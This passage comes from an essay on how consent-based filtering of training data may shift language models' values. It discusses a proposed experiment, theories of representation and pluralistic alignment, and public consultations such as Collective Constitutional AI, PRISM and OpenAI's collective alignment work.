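Missing chats and missing ratings have different effects. A shared chat mainly adds the user's question to the training data. In WildChat, OpenAI's models wrote the answers, and Bhatia and colleagues think the high share of neutral replies reflects GPT-3.5's cautious style. If few pensioners share their chats, the data will contain fewer questions about pensions, but the model won't necessarily become less sympathetic to pensioners.

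Ratings express opinions more directly, and training can magnify a small imbalance in them. Suppose users split evenly between two answers about assisted dying, and 80% of those who prefer the first answer share their data, compared with 60% of those who prefer the second. About 57% of the shared ratings would then favour the first answer. A survey of the users who share their data would be off by seven points, but a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to score the first answer higher, and a chatbot trained to maximise that score could end up giving it nearly every time.

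Chats can also add text to the training data that a site's owner has tried to exclude. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block OpenAI's training crawler but allow the separate program that fetches pages when a user asks about them. The page can then appear in the user's conversation. If the company trains on that conversation with the user's consent, it also trains on the page's text, despite the owner's block.

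### The experiment that would test consent filtering

None of these studies compared the values of matched models trained with and without the refused text. Fan and colleagues trained such pairs but tested only their knowledge. Comparing Apertus, the Swiss model that respects retroactive opt-outs, with another developer's model wouldn't isolate the effect of consent either, because the two would differ in many other ways.

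The experiment should start from a broad web corpus such as FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu is less suitable, because its quality filter has already discarded about nine-tenths of the text, probably including a good deal of argument and personal opinion. The researchers would prepare four versions:

1. The full corpus.
2. The corpus without pages from sites that refuse AI training, including pages collected before the refusal.
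3. The corpus without an equal number of randomly chosen pages, matched to the refused pages by topic, format, date and length.
4. The corpus without an equal amount of political text from one side.

Comparing the full and consent-filtered corpora gives the total effect of respecting refusals. The matched random removal shows how much of that effect comes from who refused, rather than from having less news or medical writing. The one-sided removal checks whether the tests can detect a deliberate political skew. If they can't, their failure to detect an effect from refusals is only weak evidence that there is none.

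All the models need the same design and the same number of training tokens. The researchers must train several on each corpus, because models that start from different random numbers will give somewhat different answers even when trained on the same text. Suppose the share of supportive answers on a topic varies between such models with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between two corpora would then be about 5.8 points with five models per corpus and about 3.8 points with ten.

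A company could afford to train forty small models, though most universities could not. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that training a model with 774 million parameters on 26.5 billion tokens cost $1,440. At the same price for computation, training a model of the size Fan and colleagues used on 100 billion tokens would cost about $10,500, and training forty would cost about $420,000. It would be cheaper to train an existing model further, with and without the refused pages, but that model may already have learned from those pages or from copies of them.

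Before training, the researchers should compare the refused pages with the rest and record which opinions become rarer without them. They could then predict where the models' answers will change, instead of searching hundreds of questions for a difference that might arise by chance. The questions should cover the views of small groups as well as familiar political issues, and the scoring should separate moderate answers from refusals to answer. The researchers would test each model with open questions and with agree-or-disagree statements worded in many ways. People who don't know which corpus a model was trained on should check a sample of the ratings.

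The researchers would test every model before and after identical post-training. They would decide in advance how large a difference matters, say five percentage points. A difference of at least that size between the consent-filtered models and those with the matched random removal would count as evidence of consent bias, provided it exceeded the margin of error, held across wordings and went in the predicted direction. If the difference vanished after post-training, developers would have less reason to worry about refusals of consent and more reason to examine their example answers.

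The researchers could conclude that refusals make no important difference only if the margin of error were narrow enough to rule out a five-point change and the one-sided removal had a clear effect. Even then, the finding would apply only to small models. Larger models can learn more from rare pages, so removing those pages could affect them more, and the researchers would need to repeat the main comparison with models of at least 7 billion parameters.

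## Whether a model's values should mirror a population

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that the consent-filtered models supported assisted dying five percentage points less often than the models trained on the full corpus. Anyone claiming that the filtered models misrepresent people would first have to say which people a model should represent. The full-corpus models might be further from those people's views.

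A developer also has to decide what the model should do when people disagree. If a user asks whether a city should have more car-free streets, the model could set out the range of views people hold, argue from whichever priority the user names, or give each answer as often as the population does. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call these aims Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively.

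Only the last is mirroring in the strict sense, and it is a strange rule for moral advice. If 10% of a population thinks that wives should obey their husbands, a model that matched the population would tell about one user in ten that they should. A model can also match the overall figure while getting every group wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures still reproduces the overall 50%.

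### Whose values could be the target

The case for counting everyone alive is that one model may answer people in every country, and nobody's opinion matters more because of where they live. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes global alignment as matching the future to the full will of humanity. Iason Gabriel gives more practical reasons in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Advanced AI may be as hard to divide into national versions as the internet, and decent people from different societies often conflict because their ideas of right and wrong differ.

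Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people across the world could endorse, each for their own reasons. His main candidate is human rights, which some people support because they believe life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare. However, the principles with the widest support cover the fewest situations. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but that right doesn't help a chatbot advise someone about an ageing parent. Rights to healthcare or education give more guidance, though fewer people support them.

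A country's citizens are an easier group to mirror because they already have courts, elections and some shared public principles. A model that follows those principles applies rules its users have a part in making, which matters most when a court or a welfare office uses the model. Gabriel argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that AI systems subject to egalitarian norms of justice must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. But a national majority may approve of oppression, and Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people use AI there.

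Others would let each user set the values, since the user knows her own life and has to live with the advice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that a small, central group can decide what counts as a good answer for everyone. But what a user asks for may harm others, and Gabriel adds that people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less than they deserve. For example, a girl who has always been told she is bad at mathematics may ask for a tutor who expects little of her.

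The group of people a model affects is wider than its users. It includes the tenant whose landlord asks a chatbot for grounds to evict him. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine an argument for giving all these people a say:

1. A model's built-in rules can coerce people, for example if a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat.
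2. Coercion needs a justification, and developers can't supply one by proving that their rules are morally correct, because reasonable people disagree about ethics.
3. A decision by everyone affected would supply a political justification instead.
4. Moral experts who set the rules alone could neither justify the coercion nor avoid it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems at every step. The assistant coerces nobody if the user can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, so experts could avoid coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several differently aligned systems. A vote assumes that everyone should count equally, which some of the people affected may reject. The rules that everyone accepts may be too few to regulate a model at all. They ultimately favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input.

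Their point about switching depends on rival systems having different values. People may have less choice between companies than it seems, because the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues compared leaned the same way on all eight policy issues.

Finally, a model's values might need good reasons behind them, regardless of what any population thinks. Past majorities accepted serious injustices, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality because we may be making similar mistakes. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, produced text condemning interracial marriage, which would not be justified just because most people at the time agreed. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but not as the final standard.

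But a developer can't simply build the correct moral theory into a model. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory is wholly right. He thinks even a true one would not persuade everybody, so building it into a powerful technology could become a form of domination. He asks instead which principles people would accept as fair, for instance if they had to choose them without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) likewise argue that the common formula of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant has the wrong kind of justification.

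I think the last position is the most convincing for a model's own moral judgements.

A poll can't show that a piece of advice is good, but a population's views still matter for other tasks. If a user asks what Poles think about abortion, the answer should match their views, and if she asks for the arguments, the model should include the ones people find persuasive.

### Whether a corpus can represent people at all

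An unfiltered corpus gives more weight to people who write more, so it may not reflect a population's values even before anyone refuses consent. Refusals therefore don't necessarily make a model's values less representative. In a forum with 1,000 members, for example, ten might write 1,000 posts each while the other 990 write five each. The ten would supply two-thirds of the posts. If eight of them favour a policy that 20% of the others support, supporters write about 60% of the posts but make up only 21% of the members. If all ten refused consent, the remaining posts would match the members' opinions almost exactly.

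Text also contains many opinions its writers don't hold. A historian quotes a Nazi speech to explain it, and a judge sets out the losing side's case before rejecting it. People who publish nothing appear only in what others write about them.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses of representation in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. Substantive representation means acting for them, and is judged by whether the representative serves their interests. A representative can do this without resembling them, as when a lawyer who isn't shy in court represents a shy client well.

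A corpus usually resembles a population badly, if at all, and it can't act for anyone. Its writers didn't choose one another as spokespeople, and the public can't vote them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wendy Salkin's account of people whom an audience "conscripts" as representatives without their agreement. Salkin thinks an audience should treat someone as speaking for a group only if, among other conditions, that person knows enough, is willing and has the group's authorization. A forum's ten busiest members may meet none of these conditions.

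A model also represents people in the way that a portrait does. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes this kind of representation, portraying something as something, from acting for others. When members of a group refuse consent to the use of their data, the model's portrayal of the group probably suffers more than its ability to act in the group's interests, because portraying a group requires detailed knowledge of it.

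### When a group refuses

Suppose the members of a small religious movement refuse to let anyone train AI on their writing, and a nurse later asks a chatbot how to care for a patient from the movement. The developer could have trained the chatbot to say little about the movement, let it learn from what outsiders wrote, or used the members' writing against their will.

A model that says little respects the refusal, but the patient could get worse care. By default, the model learns from outsiders, since a refusal doesn't remove other people's pages. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found evidence that this can distort how a model portrays a group. They ran studies with 3,200 people covering 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.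 The researchers then asked four models from 2023 to answer in the same roles.

The researchers made 24 comparisons for each group on a question about what life is like with a given identity, using six measures on each model. In 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision, the models' portrayals were significantly closer to imitations by people outside the group than to what people with impaired vision said themselves. The same was true in 16 of the comparisons for non-binary people. One model, answering as a person with impaired vision, repeatedly related its opinions on immigration to being unable to see the border. The models also tended to make members of a group sound too much alike.

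Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a page names a group, the writer may well be someone outside that group. The study didn't test what happens when people refuse consent, but removing pages written by a group's members should make this problem worse.

Training on the movement's writing despite its refusal might help the model describe the movement more accurately. But it would also use the members' work to describe them on terms they had rejected, and give other groups a reason to stop publishing. For ordinary public facts, such as rules about blood transfusion, it seems better to train on outsiders' accounts and have the model say where its information comes from. The model should say little about private rituals. The nurse's question could justify overriding the refusal only if the information were important and nobody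 could get it by asking the movement.

A developer's obligations to the members also depend on which view of consent the developer accepts. Nobody devised these views with chatbots in mind, so the last column extends their reasoning to chatbots.

| View of consent | The refused text | What else the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Stays out | A fresh request for any new use, with no penalty for refusing |
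| Broad consent | Stays out of future training | Information about how people use the model, and an independent body that hears complaints |
| Opt-out | Stays out once members object | Clear notice, and a search for copies on other sites |
| Community governance | Shared text stays out, though a member may offer her own | Talks with the group's own institutions about how the model describes it |
| Use without consent | May go in | A public justification, independent review, and compensation for harm |

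People who withhold their text need not lose their say in the model's values, just as a person who refuses to donate blood keeps her vote on how to run the hospitals. A critic might say that they want influence without contributing, but if a say depended on contributing text, the billions of people who have never published anything would have none.

People who refuse to let a model train on their data still have a claim to be represented in its values, whichever population those values are meant to mirror. They are still citizens and members of humanity, they may use the model, and it affects them even if they don't. If a model's values should instead be justified by reasons, theirs count as much as anyone's. A fair rule for choosing the values would also have to be acceptable to someone who didn't know whether she would be among those who refused.

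### Separating the text from the values

These arguments support splitting the developer's task in two. The developer would use text only with permission, to teach the model about language and the world, and would ask invited members of the public what values the model should have. A person could then refuse one request and still accept the other.

The split is possible because post-training can change a model's values without a new corpus. It can't be complete, because leanings from pretraining persist and a panel can correct only those that somebody notices. The split also changes nothing for people whose text a developer has already used.

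*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the second half of the idea by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, 275 remained.

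Software sorted the voters into two groups by their patterns of opinion. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other that agreed. The researchers took statements in order from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. A statement with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score about 0.67 and be left out, although a large majority of voters backed it.

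*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority that votes differently from everyone else, but it does little for a religion with 2% of the population, because the software is unlikely to place its members in a group of their own.

The researchers turned the statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during post-training to judge its own answers. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

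The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

The public's model was shaped by asking a cross-section of Americans, but it scored two to three percentage points lower for every political group on a test of how closely a model's answers match American political opinion. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. In Pitkin's terms, the participants seem to have wanted a model that acts for them, without needing it to share their politics.

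The evidence that the model followed the participants' wishes is incomplete. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it obeyed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that the question was still open. The participants also didn't say what the model should do when two of their principles conflict.

### PRISM and later consultations

Most developers ask people to rate answers rather than write principles, and the choice of raters matters too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that raters' preferences may shape how a model treats people very different from them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice matters in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on controversial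 subjects, and rated the answers.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places when only African participants counted, and another fell seven places when only participants in Asia did. The researchers then drew small groups at random, let each group's ratings pick a model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups generally picked models that suited others better. Compared with models picked by representative groups of 100 Americans, those picked by groups of 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole slightly better but suited non-white people worse.

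No model in PRISM pleased a majority. Participants saw up to four answers at the start of a conversation, and Americans preferred even the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time. PRISM compared existing models without training a new one, so it shows how a panel's make-up can change which model wins, but not how much a panel can change a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied the raters, the rating scale and the method of combining conflicting ratings during training. These choices changed how the models behaved.

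OpenAI held its own consultation in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts (*Collective alignment*, 2025). A model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

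OpenAI changed some of its rules in response to the consultation and rejected or postponed other changes. Its staff made those decisions and didn't ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant. The consultation led to edits to the rules, so it offers no comparison between models trained before and after it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company is still investing in consultations of this kind.

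Research in 2026 has moved towards matching whole distributions of opinion, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers have tried to train a model to do this. One earlier method combined separate models of different communities, weighting each by the size of its community, such as the number of Democrats or Republicans. This works only if each model portrays its community well, and the results on outsiders' imitations give some reason to doubt that. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, which is the test a small religious movement would want.

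### Who agrees to sit on a panel

A panel of 1,000 people can represent a population better than trillions of words can, because a small random sample is often more representative than a huge biased one. But these panels consisted of people who had signed up for paid online work or surveys and then accepted the task, so none was a random sample and each had its own form of consent bias.

Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without the screen had produced poor data. They thought the screen would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the screen could have excluded a large minority, who may have been warier of the technology. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants all spoke English and were disproportionately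 white, Western and educated. OpenAI likewise required participants to read English.

People who refuse to let companies use their writing may also refuse to advise those companies. Even if they accept invitations at the usual rate, a movement that makes up 0.5% of the population would supply about five members of a panel of 1,000. A developer that wants to hear from such groups has to invite them separately, through people they trust, and let them comment without joining the company's platform.

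The great advantage of panels over a corpus is that the organisers know whom they invited. They can count refusals, ask a few refusers for their reasons, and compare the participants with census data. They should publish those figures, along with the rules the panel proposed and the company's reasons for rejecting any.

### Repairing the corpus

A panel can tell a developer how a model should treat a religious movement, but it can't supply much knowledge of the movement's beliefs. If refusals have left a gap in the corpus, the developer can reweight the remaining text, license some of the missing text, or pay people to write new text.

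Reweighting takes the least effort. If 80 of the movement's 100 pages disappear, the developer can train on the other 20 five times. As in UK Biobank, this works only if those who stayed resemble those who left. Here the 20 pages may come from members who disagree with the leadership, and repeating them would use their writers to represent the rest of the movement without asking them. The developer also needs a target for the weights. It can aim for equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing news, but no census shows how much of a corpus should be about medical ethics.

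Licensing brings back the missing text itself. It suits newspapers and medical sites, whose owners can sign a contract and whose information a model can't easily get elsewhere. However, it favours sources that a developer already values, and a forum's owner may sell posts that its members wanted to keep out of training data.

People who write commissioned text give the clearest consent, since they know what it is for. Whoever commissions the text can also record who wrote it, information that ordinary web text rarely includes. Wang and colleagues say it is an open question whether training on text linked to its writers' identities would avoid the distortions they found, so this approach would be worth testing.

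The main limit on paying people to write training data is quantity. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants £9 an hour. At that rate, if each person wrote 500 words an hour, a billion tokens would cost about £14 million and make up only one six-thousandth of Olmo 3's training mix. A developer could afford a smaller set for post-training, since ten thousand short essays would cost about £90,000. It could ask members of the movement to explain their beliefs, correct the model's mistakes about them and describe where they disagree with one another. Those who accept may still differ from those who decline, so the developer should record how many declined.
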